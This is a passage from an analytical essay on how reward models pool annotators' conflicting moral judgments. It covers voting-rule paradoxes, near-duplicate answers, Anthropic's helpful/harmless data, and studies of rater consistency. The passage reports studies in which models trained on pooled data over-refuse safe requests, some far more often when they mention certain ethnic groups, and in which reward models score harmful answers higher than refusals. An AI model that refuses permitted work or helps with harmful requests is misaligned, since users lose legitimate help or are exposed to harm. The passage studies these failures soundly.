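Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no learning method can avoid this. They imagine two answers and two possible populations. In the first population, half the people rate the second answer 3 points above the first and half rate it 1 point below. In the second population, half rate it 1 point above and half rate it 3 points below. Both populations split evenly when comparing the answers, but the second answer is better on average in the first population and worse in the second. An algorithm given only comparisons must produce the same output for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them.

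They also give a more practical example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US government programme for low-income students, but the information matters enormously to a minority. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out, because a mild preference counts as much as a desperate one.

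The same paper gives a more favourable result when hidden context scatters people's ratings in the same way for every answer. The learned order then matches the order of average ratings. Ratings scatter in roughly this way when annotators disagree because they are tired or careless. In a contested case the scatter is far from uniform, because the verdicts divide people much more than the neutral answer does.

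Slightly richer data would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to recover the mix of types in the population, but one is not. The time annotators take to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is. But moral conviction may not fit on a scale at all. A member of the sanctity camp may object to A absolutely, and would find it strange that enough enthusiasm in the autonomy camp could outweigh the objection.

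### How the set of answers changes the winner

A Borda score is an average over the other answers in the set, so it depends on which answers the developer happened to include.

Suppose a different hundred annotators compare only A, B and C. These annotators do see the answers as points on a line, with A the most permissive, B the strictest and C in between. Fifty-five rank them A, C, B and forty-five rank them B, C, A. A has the highest Borda score at 0.55, followed by C at 0.50 and B at 0.45.

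Suppose the language model that writes the answers also produces a paraphrase of B that gives the same verdict in slightly clumsier words. Everybody ranks the paraphrase just below B. Nobody has changed their mind about assisted dying, and A still scores 0.55. But B's score rises to (0.45 + 0.45 + 1) / 3, or 0.633, because it beats the paraphrase in every comparison. B now has the highest score, although fifty-five of the hundred annotators prefer both A and C to it.

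A paraphrase can change the scores even if it is as good as the original. Without D, the first hundred annotators give A a score of 0.505, B 0.5 and C 0.495. If the set contains two equally good versions of C, B's score rises to 0.557 because B usually beats C, and A's falls to 0.45 because A usually loses to C.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, produced a reversal of this kind in a trained model. They started from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and generated 2,048 artificial comparisons about favourite colours. In the simulated population, three people in five ranked blue first, then red, then green, and the other two ranked red first, then green, then blue. With all three colours included, standard training produced a model that almost always output "red", although the majority preferred blue. When the researchers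 removed green, the model output "blue". Everyone ranked red above green, so including green had given red extra wins in the comparisons.

Near-duplicates are likely to be common in real comparison data because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a language model asked the same question many times tends to give a few substantive answers in many wordings. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard training method is sensitive to near-duplicates and demonstrated the effect with the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original dataset gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. After the researchers added near-copies of some answers, descriptions about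 art scored highest.

Their remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. An answer's weight depends on how much of the space of possible answers lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the set, so two near-copies together get about the weight one would have had alone. In the Paris study, this weighting kept the scores for the three topics about the same with and without the copies. Procaccia and colleagues caution that they built the case to illustrate the problem, and that it does not show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

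The remedy also needs a measure of which answers count as close, and this is harder for moral questions than for descriptions of Paris. A measure based on general text similarity could easily treat "a doctor may act if the patient asks" and "a doctor may act if the patient's family asks" as near-copies, although most people in all three camps would consider them very different.

Sampling can therefore affect a moral verdict before any annotator has made a choice. If the model that writes the answers tends to produce five versions of one position and one of another, the learned scores reflect that imbalance as well as the annotators' views.

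### Coherence across questions

The reward model gives each answer one number, so its ranking of the answers to a question can never contain a cycle, no matter how confused the comparisons are. A consistent ranking therefore doesn't show whether the annotators share a moral language. Any incoherence in the model's rankings has to appear between questions.

We can illustrate this by asking the original three camps three linked questions. Is a competent patient's request reason enough for a doctor to switch off a ventilator? Must the same rule apply to giving a lethal drug? Is such a request reason enough to give the drug?

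| Camp | Is a request enough to switch off a ventilator? | Must the same rule apply to a lethal drug? | Is a request enough to give the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (34) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanctity of life (33) | Yes | No | No |
| Relief of suffering (33) | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (67) | Yes (67) | No (66) |

Each camp is consistent. The sanctity camp thinks switching off a ventilator lets the illness take its course, whereas the drug kills. The relief camp sees no moral difference between the two acts, but thinks that in both cases a doctor must also judge that the suffering has no other remedy. However, most annotators think a request is enough for the ventilator, most think the same rule applies to the drug, and most think a request is not enough for the drug. These three majority views contradict one another when combined.

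This is the discursive dilemma, which also arose when the three annotators judged a dementia patient's earlier request. It came to attention through the study of courts. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives the standard case, in which most judges find that there was a valid contract and most find that the defendant broke it, but most also find the defendant not liable.

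Bradley–Terry training does not prevent this, because it guarantees a consistent order only among answers to the same prompt, and no annotator compares an answer about ventilators with an answer about lethal drugs. The best fit therefore follows the majority on each question, as it did for the dementia patient.

A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem either. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, discuss a theorem they had proved two years earlier. It shows that no procedure meeting a few modest conditions can turn every possible combination of consistent individual judgments into consistent group judgments. The conditions are that everyone's judgments count equally and that the group's verdict on each proposition depends only on people's verdicts on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition.

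A real reward model breaks the last condition because comparisons on one question also change the scores on others, which could restore consistency. The network might treat ventilators and lethal drugs as similar enough to give them the same answer. It would then either approve both, against the 66 annotators who opposed the drug, or reject both, against the 67 who supported switching off the ventilator. Which majority lost would depend on the similarities the network had learned, many of them probably from its base model.

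A model could also avoid contradicting itself by answering all three questions as D does, setting out the competing views without giving a verdict. It would then pass the test of coherence, and perhaps acceptance. It would do less well on extension, since people could predict that it would be neutral about the next case but could not learn from it what a doctor should do.

### Majority labels and other voting rules

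Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several choices for each pair of answers, keep the majority's choice as the label and discard the rest as noise. Reward models trained on these labels rank answers by the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests each answer wins.

For the original hundred annotators, D wins three contests and A, B and C win one each, so D still comes first and the other three tie. With the groups of fifty-five and forty-five, A wins every contest whether or not the set includes the paraphrase of B. The Copeland rule is more stable than the Borda rule here, but it achieves this by discarding the minority's votes in each contest. A 55 to 45 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote, so nobody can tell from the labels that the annotators disagreed.

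Many datasets record only one person's choice for each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that training on such data respects pairwise majorities. This is probably less reassuring than it sounds for contested cases, since the majority for each pair is then only one person's opinion.

The rule for combining people's choices can matter as much as the choices. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options A, B, C, four rank them A, C, B, nine rank them B, C, A, four rank them C, A, B and two rank them C, B, A. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and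 the ranked pairs method puts B first by ignoring the narrowest of these majorities, A over B. If the options were moral verdicts, any of the three could be described as what the voters collectively prefer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that a developer can calculate both Borda and Copeland results from the share of annotators who prefer each answer in each pair. A developer could therefore learn those shares first, then choose a rule openly and give reasons for it, whereas standard training builds in a rule without an explicit choice.

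They also warn that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their views. In the example with fifty-five and forty-five annotators, the minority gets its last choice, A. If all forty-five pretended to prefer C to B, C would beat B unanimously and score 0.725, enough to defeat A. The minority would then get its second choice. Paid annotators rarely know how others are choosing, so this is probably a minor risk in ordinary data collection. The risk would be larger if campaigners on either side of a moral dispute knew that their choices would train a widely used chatbot.

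### Later training and the alternative without scores

Later training magnifies small gaps in the scores, as it did with the earlier split of 52 to 48, and it can do the same to the near tie between the three verdicts. Without D, the original annotators' comparisons produce scores for A, B and C that differ by less than 0.03, and only because the autonomy camp has one extra member. If the language model began by giving each verdict equally often and β, the strength of training, were 100, the trained model would give A 75% of the time, B 20% and C 5%. Chance can decide such cases. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated a population split equally among three rankings that form a cycle, standard training led the model to answer "green" every time, although the population favoured no colour overall.

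Nash learning avoids this by not using scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) starts from a model that predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. These predictions can include cycles. Developers then look for a language model whose answers people would prefer to those of any rival model at least half the time. This solution is a Nash equilibrium, the game theory term for a state in which neither of two competing players can gain by changing strategy.

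For a single question, the ideal solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. With the original camps, the lottery gives A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. This mixture wins exactly half of the comparisons against any one of the three answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a second model with a method of this kind on their cyclic population, and it gave each colour about a third of the time.

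When one answer beats all the others by majority, the lottery gives that answer every time. With D in the set, Nash learning therefore chooses D, as Borda-based training does. With the groups of fifty-five and forty-five annotators, it always chooses A. The paraphrase of B makes no difference there, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery in other cases.

They also report that, in one sense, the lottery is the best rule available. Suppose annotators do have ratings from 0 to 1 and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, and let η measure how reliably they pick the answer they rate higher. In the worst case, the best possible average rating is about η/2 times what the lottery achieves. When η is large, no rule that sees one anonymous comparison from each annotator can improve appreciably on that factor. For Borda-based training, the worst-case factor is at least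 about η and could be as high as a multiple of η squared.

That guarantee concerns average satisfaction, and a moral adviser needs more than that. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may be a reason not to always give the same response to a controversial question, since any single response leaves out considerations on one side. A lottery over A, B and C preserves the disagreement, and every answer it produces reflects a view that some annotators hold. But the model would not consistently express any of these views, and a family that asked about assisted dying twice could receive permission the first time and a refusal the second.

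## Helpfulness and harmlessness: two standards pooled in one reward model

The annotators in the assisted-dying example were hypothetical. Researchers often use a real dataset that pools two standards, made up of comparisons Anthropic collected to train a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Crowd workers in the United States chatted with a language model that offered two answers at each turn. In one task, they asked for help with writing, planning or factual questions and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Developers reverse those harmfulness choices before training, so that the less harmful answer counts as preferred.

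Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) report in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* that developers have used the data to train more than 500 publicly available reward models.

Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its own researchers later judged a sample of the comparisons and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The two standards conflict when a user asks for harmful help, because the most helpful answer is also the most harmful. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa.

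### The instruction as hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of an answer as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context. Pooled comparisons show only how often u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z) as z varies. The hidden context could be the annotator's identity, the instruction they followed, a lapse of attention, or a fact that only they knew. Training merges these influences into scores that, under ideal conditions, rank answers by Borda count.

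In Anthropic's data, the hidden variable z is the instruction, but the requests largely reveal it. Ordinary requests came mostly from the helpfulness task, and requests for harmful help came mostly from the harmlessness task. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on the original labels, the pooled model scored answers by the standard that the request indicated. Bai and colleagues had suggested that pooled models may "first classify the data" and then choose a score.

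This result is fairly encouraging, because a person can consistently hold the rule "help people unless the request is dangerous", and most users would probably accept it. The longer guidance for the helpfulness task already pointed workers towards this rule by telling them that the AI should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests.

To study what happens when the request gives no such clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues picked half of the comparisons at random and had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 relabel them under the opposite instruction. An ordinary request might now have a label based on harmlessness, and a request for harmful help might have one based on helpfulness. When GPT-3.5 used the original worker's standard, it agreed with the worker 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers did.

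The new labels probably made the conflict sharper than it had been for the workers, because GPT-3.5's helpfulness instructions closely followed the workers' guidance but left out the sentence about refusing inappropriate requests.

### Three reward models compared

The researchers trained three reward models from Llama 2 7B, an openly available language model from Meta. They trained one on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels and one on both. They then ran two tests. The first used 187 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and an answer that helped. The second used requests from the helpfulness task and measured how often each model gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen as more helpful.

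| Training labels | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness-only model almost always scored the refusal higher, but on ordinary requests it did no better than chance. The pooled model kept about four fifths of the helpfulness-only model's advantage over chance and scored the harmful answer higher less than half as often as that model did. For ordinary use, the pooled model is clearly the best of the three.

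The pooled model does much worse where the two standards conflict. It scored the harmful answer higher in 47 of the 187 cases, compared with 98 for the helpfulness-only model and 7 for the harmlessness-only model. Its failure rate is a little under halfway between the other two, roughly what we would expect from averaging. A language model trained on these scores would be rewarded for giving the harmful answer in those 47 cases.

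The 47 verdicts could be a sensible weighing of benefit against harm, since a person who weighed the two consistently would sometimes help with a mildly harmful request. We can't tell from the percentages whether the 47 cases were the mild ones. But the workers on the harmlessness task would have rejected these verdicts, and so would many on the helpfulness task if they followed the guidance about refusing. The pooled model comes close to being an incoherent average on these requests, because few of the original workers held its verdicts.

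### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to find such conflicts without knowing which instruction each person followed. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. This distribution should cover the values the answer would have under different hidden contexts.

In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs the centre μ and the width σ of a bell curve for each answer. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers a to b is

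P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training fits μ and σ to the choices in the same way as Bradley–Terry scores. The categorical version uses ten evenly spaced scores and gives each one a probability. It can therefore represent an answer that half the annotators love and half detest, with nobody in between.

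A model can learn a spread of scores for an answer from comparisons that record only which answer won, because the spread affects how often the answer beats strong and weak opponents. Suppose half the annotators rank an answer above everything else and half rank it below everything else. It will win half of its comparisons against excellent answers and half against terrible ones. No single score predicts this, because a middling answer should lose to the excellent ones and beat the terrible ones. A very wide spread predicts it quite well.

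The method is still subject to the proof that comparisons can't fully reveal how strongly people feel. Its formula also treats the two answers' scores as independent, although the same annotator judges both answers by the same standard. And a developer can't learn from a wide spread who disagrees or why.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, the researchers use a quantity called r²:

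r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within each answer's spread)

This measure runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value means that hidden context explains more of the variation. The mean-and-variance model gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. On this measure, hidden context accounts for 11% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 47% in the pooled data.

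The categorical version gave an r² of 0.63 for helpfulness labels, 0.53 for harmlessness labels and 0.41 for pooled labels, so pooling lowered r² in both versions. But the other version gave 0.53 for pooled labels, the same value the categorical version gave for harmlessness labels alone. A developer therefore can't read much into a single r² value without comparing it with another, most naturally that of a model trained on one standard.

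### Scoring by the low end

The spread can also change which answer wins. Suppose a harmful answer has an average score (μ) of 1 and a width (σ) of 2, while a refusal has an average of 0.5 and a width of 0.5. The harmful answer wins on average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead score each answer by the 1st percentile of its spread, which for a bell curve is about μ − 2.33σ. The harmful answer then scores −3.65 and the refusal −0.66, so the refusal wins.

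With the categorical version, this change reduced how often the harmful answer scored higher, from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. With the mean-and-variance version, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.4% to 66.4%.

The starting points of 32.1% and 30.5% are both worse than the ordinary pooled model's 25.1%, so it is fairer to compare 25.1% with 13.4%. On that comparison, the categorical version nearly halves the failures but loses two points of helpfulness accuracy. It still fails more than three times as often as the harmlessness-only model.

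Scoring by the low end works somewhat like a veto, because an answer that a minority finds terrible scores badly even if everyone else likes it. That suits requests for harmful help, where most people would share the objection on reflection. It is harder to defend in contested cases, where any camp could block a verdict it hated. In the assisted-dying example, about a third of the annotators rank each firm verdict last, so all three verdicts would probably get wide spreads. The neutral answer, which everybody ranks second, would get a narrow spread and win by even more.

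### What later studies found

The pooled model trained on the original labels seemed to have learned when each standard applies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested whether such models had learned the standards themselves. They reused the relabelled comparisons, specified the standard for each model to use, and varied how often it matched the type of request. When standard and request type had always matched in training, as in Anthropic's original data, accuracy on mismatched cases, such as an ordinary request judged for harmlessness, was just under 55%. Accuracy improved with more mismatched training examples.

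So the models had mostly learned which answers are preferred for each type of request. In terms of the extension test, they had learned a rule for familiar cases but not the standards that would carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a similar weakness in a simulation with only one standard. It gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. The two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in the training answers. The reward model was 67.8% accurate on new answers of the same kind, but 59.7% accurate on answers where one quality tended to come without the other. A reward model can thus appear to have learned a pooled standard well because the standard's parts rarely conflict in the data.

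Sorting requests by type can also go wrong when a model relies on superficial cues. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, trained three older language models directly on Anthropic's comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-2 Large refused 0.1% of safe requests after training on the helpfulness half and 33.7% after training on the whole dataset. Its refusals of unsafe requests rose from 0.08% to 61.2%, as intended. But it refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words for some groups appear more often in the harmlessness half. The researchers suspect that the models learned to associate those groups with harm, though presumably no worker on either task thought that naming an ethnic group made a question dangerous.

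Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on the original data, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. For each test, they measured how often the pooled model was right on items that at least one of the single-standard models had got right. The average was 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. Pooled models kept simple behaviour, such as refusing offensive requests, but did badly on tests where a poor answer looks helpful.

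These averages probably make pooling look worse than it is, because a model that favours refusal everywhere gets full credit for every refusal it happens to get right. The same study's accuracy figures on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, show the problem:

| Reward model | Safe request: scored the helpful answer higher | Unsafe request: scored the refusal higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% |
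| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% |

The pooled model distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones to a useful degree, while neither single-standard model does. But in a separate test of refusing dangerous requests, the harmlessness-only models were 95.8% accurate and the pooled ones 41.6%.

Tanwar and Atanasova also compared the neurons most active on helpfulness data with those most active on harmlessness data. The two sets overlapped by about half, compared with 30% expected by chance. They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-standard model into the pooled one. The two transplants tended to change accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tests, but showed no clear pattern on helpfulness tests. This is some evidence that pooling makes the standards compete for the same parts of a network.

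Larger models may have less trouble learning both standards. Bai and colleagues compared models with 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight lowered the small model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% and the large model's by only 1.5%. Tanwar and Atanasova studied only small models.

Developers can respond to such conflicts by dropping the comparisons on which the standards disagree. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two to five objectives, keeping a separate label for each. Dropping the conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that conflicting pairs are useful as long as the developer knows which standard produced which label. The labels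 came from reward models, though, so the study provides little evidence about how people disagree.

### Instructions and moral traditions

One objection to using any of this as evidence about moral disagreement is that the workers chose the more helpful or the more harmful answer because Anthropic told them to. Neither standard is a moral tradition, and one person could apply both. Anthropic often invited workers on the harmful-behaviour task to switch to the helpfulness task, which did not require them to change their moral outlook.

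The objection is right about what the two standards are, and the instructions may also have exaggerated the conflict between them. Chehbouni and colleagues note that the harmlessness task asked workers only which answer was more harmful. Real moral traditions rarely judge by a single consideration. If Catholics and utilitarians had judged the same requests for harmful help, they would probably have agreed on most of them, and a pooled model would have averaged over much less disagreement.

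The harmlessness data are also a poor record of any moral standard. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred answers in that half. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a useful reply. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative, so a reward model can't learn from those comparisons what a good answer looks like.

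But the objection doesn't apply to how training combines the choices. The Borda theorem holds whether hidden context comes from an instruction or from a religious upbringing, because the reward model is trained only on the choices.

Moral traditions are harder to pool than instructions in one respect. In Anthropic's original data, the request usually showed which standard applied, so a network could learn to sort the cases. In a contested moral case, the standard depends on the annotator. Everyone who judges the assisted-dying answers reads the same question, which doesn't show whether a given annotator cares most about autonomy or the sanctity of life. The relabelled data, on which the pooled model did badly, resemble this situation more closely than the original data do. A developer can also easily record which instruction a worker followed, but to record which moral tradition lay behind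 a choice, the developer would have to ask the annotators, and many of them might not know.

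## Malaysian raters who accepted more than one answer

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator who thinks that two answers about assisted dying are both fine still has to pick one, and the record looks the same as if she found the other answer intolerable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed this constraint by showing 20 Malaysians three answers to each prompt and letting them accept all, some or none.

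The researchers chose Malaysia because people there often approach the same question from different histories, religions and languages. Their first example is the date of independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore united. A Malaysian who would give one date might readily accept the other.

The researchers collected discussions from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and had a language model write prompts on recurring topics such as religion, language and working life. Three models, including the one that wrote the prompts, each wrote one answer to every prompt. The researchers told the first to support the position in the prompt, the second to oppose it and the third to weigh both sides. Three participants then marked each answer separately as acceptable or not and wrote a short reason.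 After filtering, the data covered 107 prompts.

At least two of the three raters accepted two or more answers on 85 of the prompts (79%). One prompt was about the use of Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted an answer with practical advice about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between the national language and the way companies communicate.

A developer who kept only the most accepted answer to each prompt would discard any second answer that raters also accepted. Under this rule, answer A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14. But a majority of raters accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73, so counting only wins greatly understates how widely C was accepted.

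The results suggest that pairwise comparisons miss overlap in the answers people accept. Two annotators who choose opposite answers may each be willing to accept the other's choice. If each does so for their own reasons, they have something like a small overlapping consensus, but a preference dataset records only their disagreement.

### How much overlap chance would produce

The raters accepted 625 of 963 answers (64.9%), so the answers they accepted would overlap a lot even if their judgments were unrelated.

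Suppose every rater accepts every answer with a probability of 0.649, independently of everything else. The chance that at least two of three raters accept a given answer is

3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ = 0.717

The chance that at least two of the three answers reach that threshold has the same form:

3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ = 0.805

So if raters were independent, about 80% of prompts, or 86 of the 107, would have two or more answers that a majority accepted. Chua and colleagues found 85 such prompts.

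If the three raters instead always agreed about each answer, and still accepted 64.9% of answers, the figure would be 72%. That is slightly lower than the figure with no agreement at all, so the 79% mostly results from how often people said yes.

The same assumption reproduces the study's other main results. The predictions below use each answer position's acceptance rate, which was 66% for A, 69% for B and 60% for C.

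| | Found | Predicted if acceptances are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted answers | 85 | 86 |
| Prompts where A, B and C had majority acceptance | 79, 80, 73 | 78, 82, 70 |
| Prompts won by A, B and C under the single-winner rule | 57, 36, 14 | 58, 35, 14 |
| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted answers | 23 | 20 |

The third row also depends on the assumption that ties go to the earlier letter. This matters because 44 of the 107 prompts had no single most accepted answer, and Chua and colleagues describe the tie-breaking rule as arbitrary. Raters accepted B more often than A overall, 220 times to 212, so A's apparent dominance may come mostly from that rule.

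The researchers checked whether some participants were accepting answers indiscriminately, and found that people who accepted more answers were no less likely to accept the ones that a majority accepted. But independent raters would pass this check too, because whenever one of them accepts an answer, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the other two does, however many answers the first rater tends to accept.

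The headline figure can't separate shared ground from leniency, but that doesn't mean the raters were careless. The written reasons that the paper quotes or summarises are sensible, and slightly more prompts than predicted had several unanimously accepted answers, though the difference is well within the range of chance. The instructions may have encouraged leniency, since they told participants that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept all three.

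The answers may also have been so similar that a rater could accept two without accepting rival moral views. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the models often did not follow the stance they were given and moved towards hedged positions on sensitive prompts. Team members labelled the answers "pluralist" 404 times, "pragmatist" 310 times and "institutionalist" 176 times, and used no other label more than 15 times.

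A better test would measure how often raters from different communities accept the same answer, compared with how often they would by chance. This study can't do that reliably because it has only 20 participants, nine Chinese Malaysian and five Malay, and assigned them to prompts at random. Including some deliberately bad answers would also help, since raters who accepted those too would clearly be lenient.

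### What a reward model would keep

Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and their single-winner rule is harsher on a close second answer than ordinary training, which uses Bradley–Terry scores. If annotators split 55 to 45 between two answers, those scores differ by only 0.20, and the second answer still scores well above one that most people reject.

Raters have to choose the second answer nearly as often as the first, though, and not just find it equally acceptable. If all the raters of the prompt about Malay had accepted both answers but slightly preferred the practical one, they would all have chosen it in a pairwise comparison, and training would push the two scores far apart.

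Later training magnifies small gaps in the scores, so it can also remove an answer that scored a close second. Halpern and colleagues call this "preference collapse". The loss that worries Chua and colleagues is therefore more likely to happen during this later training than in the reward model itself.

### The missing third option

In a dispute over self-driving cars, researchers have tested more directly what forced choices hide. The Moral Machine website showed visitors unavoidable accidents and asked whom the car should kill. From about 40 million decisions, its organisers concluded that people want cars to spare the young over the old and, less strongly, women over men and high-status people over low-status people.

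Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, repeated a simplified version of the Moral Machine experiment with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half, chosen at random, had to save one of two groups, while the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. A developer who saw only the forced choices would conclude that people want cars to discriminate by sex, although almost nobody does.

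The organisers of the Moral Machine, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), object in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options mention killing and the third does not. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run a second study in which the third option also mentioned killing. That option was still the most popular choice on most questions, but on half of them its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points.

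Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who set sliders to show how much each factor should matter. These visitors most often put the slider for sex in the middle, which fits Bigman and Gray's result. But they clearly favoured younger people over older ones, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose to treat the two equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the two methods may draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified".

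How often people choose a third option depends heavily on what that option is. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports a survey that offered "no preference" as the third option, and people chose it in nearly one in five scenarios. Having no preference between two victims is different from believing that a car should ignore who they are, but a forced choice between the victims can't show either position.

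Even when almost everybody chooses the third option, "treat them equally", their agreement may settle very little. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that this answer specifies what a car should ignore but not what it should do. A car that ignores sex could choose its victim at random, always stay on course, or alternate between staying and swerving. In their study, people liked staying on course best. People needed a more specific rule before they could agree on what the car should do, so the agreement Bigman and Gray found is real but thin, much as Quirk thought agreement that "Slavery is wrong" was.

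### Choices without a settled preference

Awad and colleagues suggest that some preferences have yet to form, which raises a problem for every dataset of human choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this problem their main argument in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on people's judgments through a reward model. They argue that researchers have spent years on how to combine annotators' responses without first asking whether the responses are preferences.

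Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave largely unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Such people have no real opinion but answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Other people care about the matter but work out a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A third group may misread the task. Ghafouri and colleagues call these responses non-attitudes, constructed preferences and measurement artifacts, and distinguish all three from genuine preferences.

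Their first evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. They found 44 cases where one person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes.

This is limited evidence about moral questions. The 25 cases were all greetings, pleasantries or factual questions. Only four of the 44 concerned contested values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as a genuine view that had not yet settled. They selected the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the cases can't show how common such disagreement is.

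In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of prompts made nearly the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of 281 judgments the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a rephrased version 0. Some of these differences may be reasonable. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, for example, only one prompt specified "without exploiting them".

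Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on average. If those lower ratings are errors, averaging would not cancel them, because they are mostly in the same direction. But the researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's usual variation. Someone who carefully distinguished mild requests about self-harm from dangerous ones would score as less consistent than someone who rated them all as very harmful, so the lower ratings may partly reflect good judgment.

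In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as the patients' dependants, drinking and chances of rejecting the organ. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

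Keswani and colleagues don't treat all of this change as error. Some participants relied more and more on a single factor as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or may have worked out what they believed. A developer who saw only the choices could not tell which, and would not know whether to train on the earlier or later answers.

These rates are too low to explain deep moral disagreement. If all annotators had the same usual answer and departed from it 20% of the time, their choices would split 80 to 20, and the Bradley–Terry model would still score the shared answer clearly higher. A split near 50 to 50 requires either people whose usual answers differ or people far less consistent than the kidney participants. On abortion and assisted dying, where many people have held their views for years, it is much more likely that their usual answers differ.

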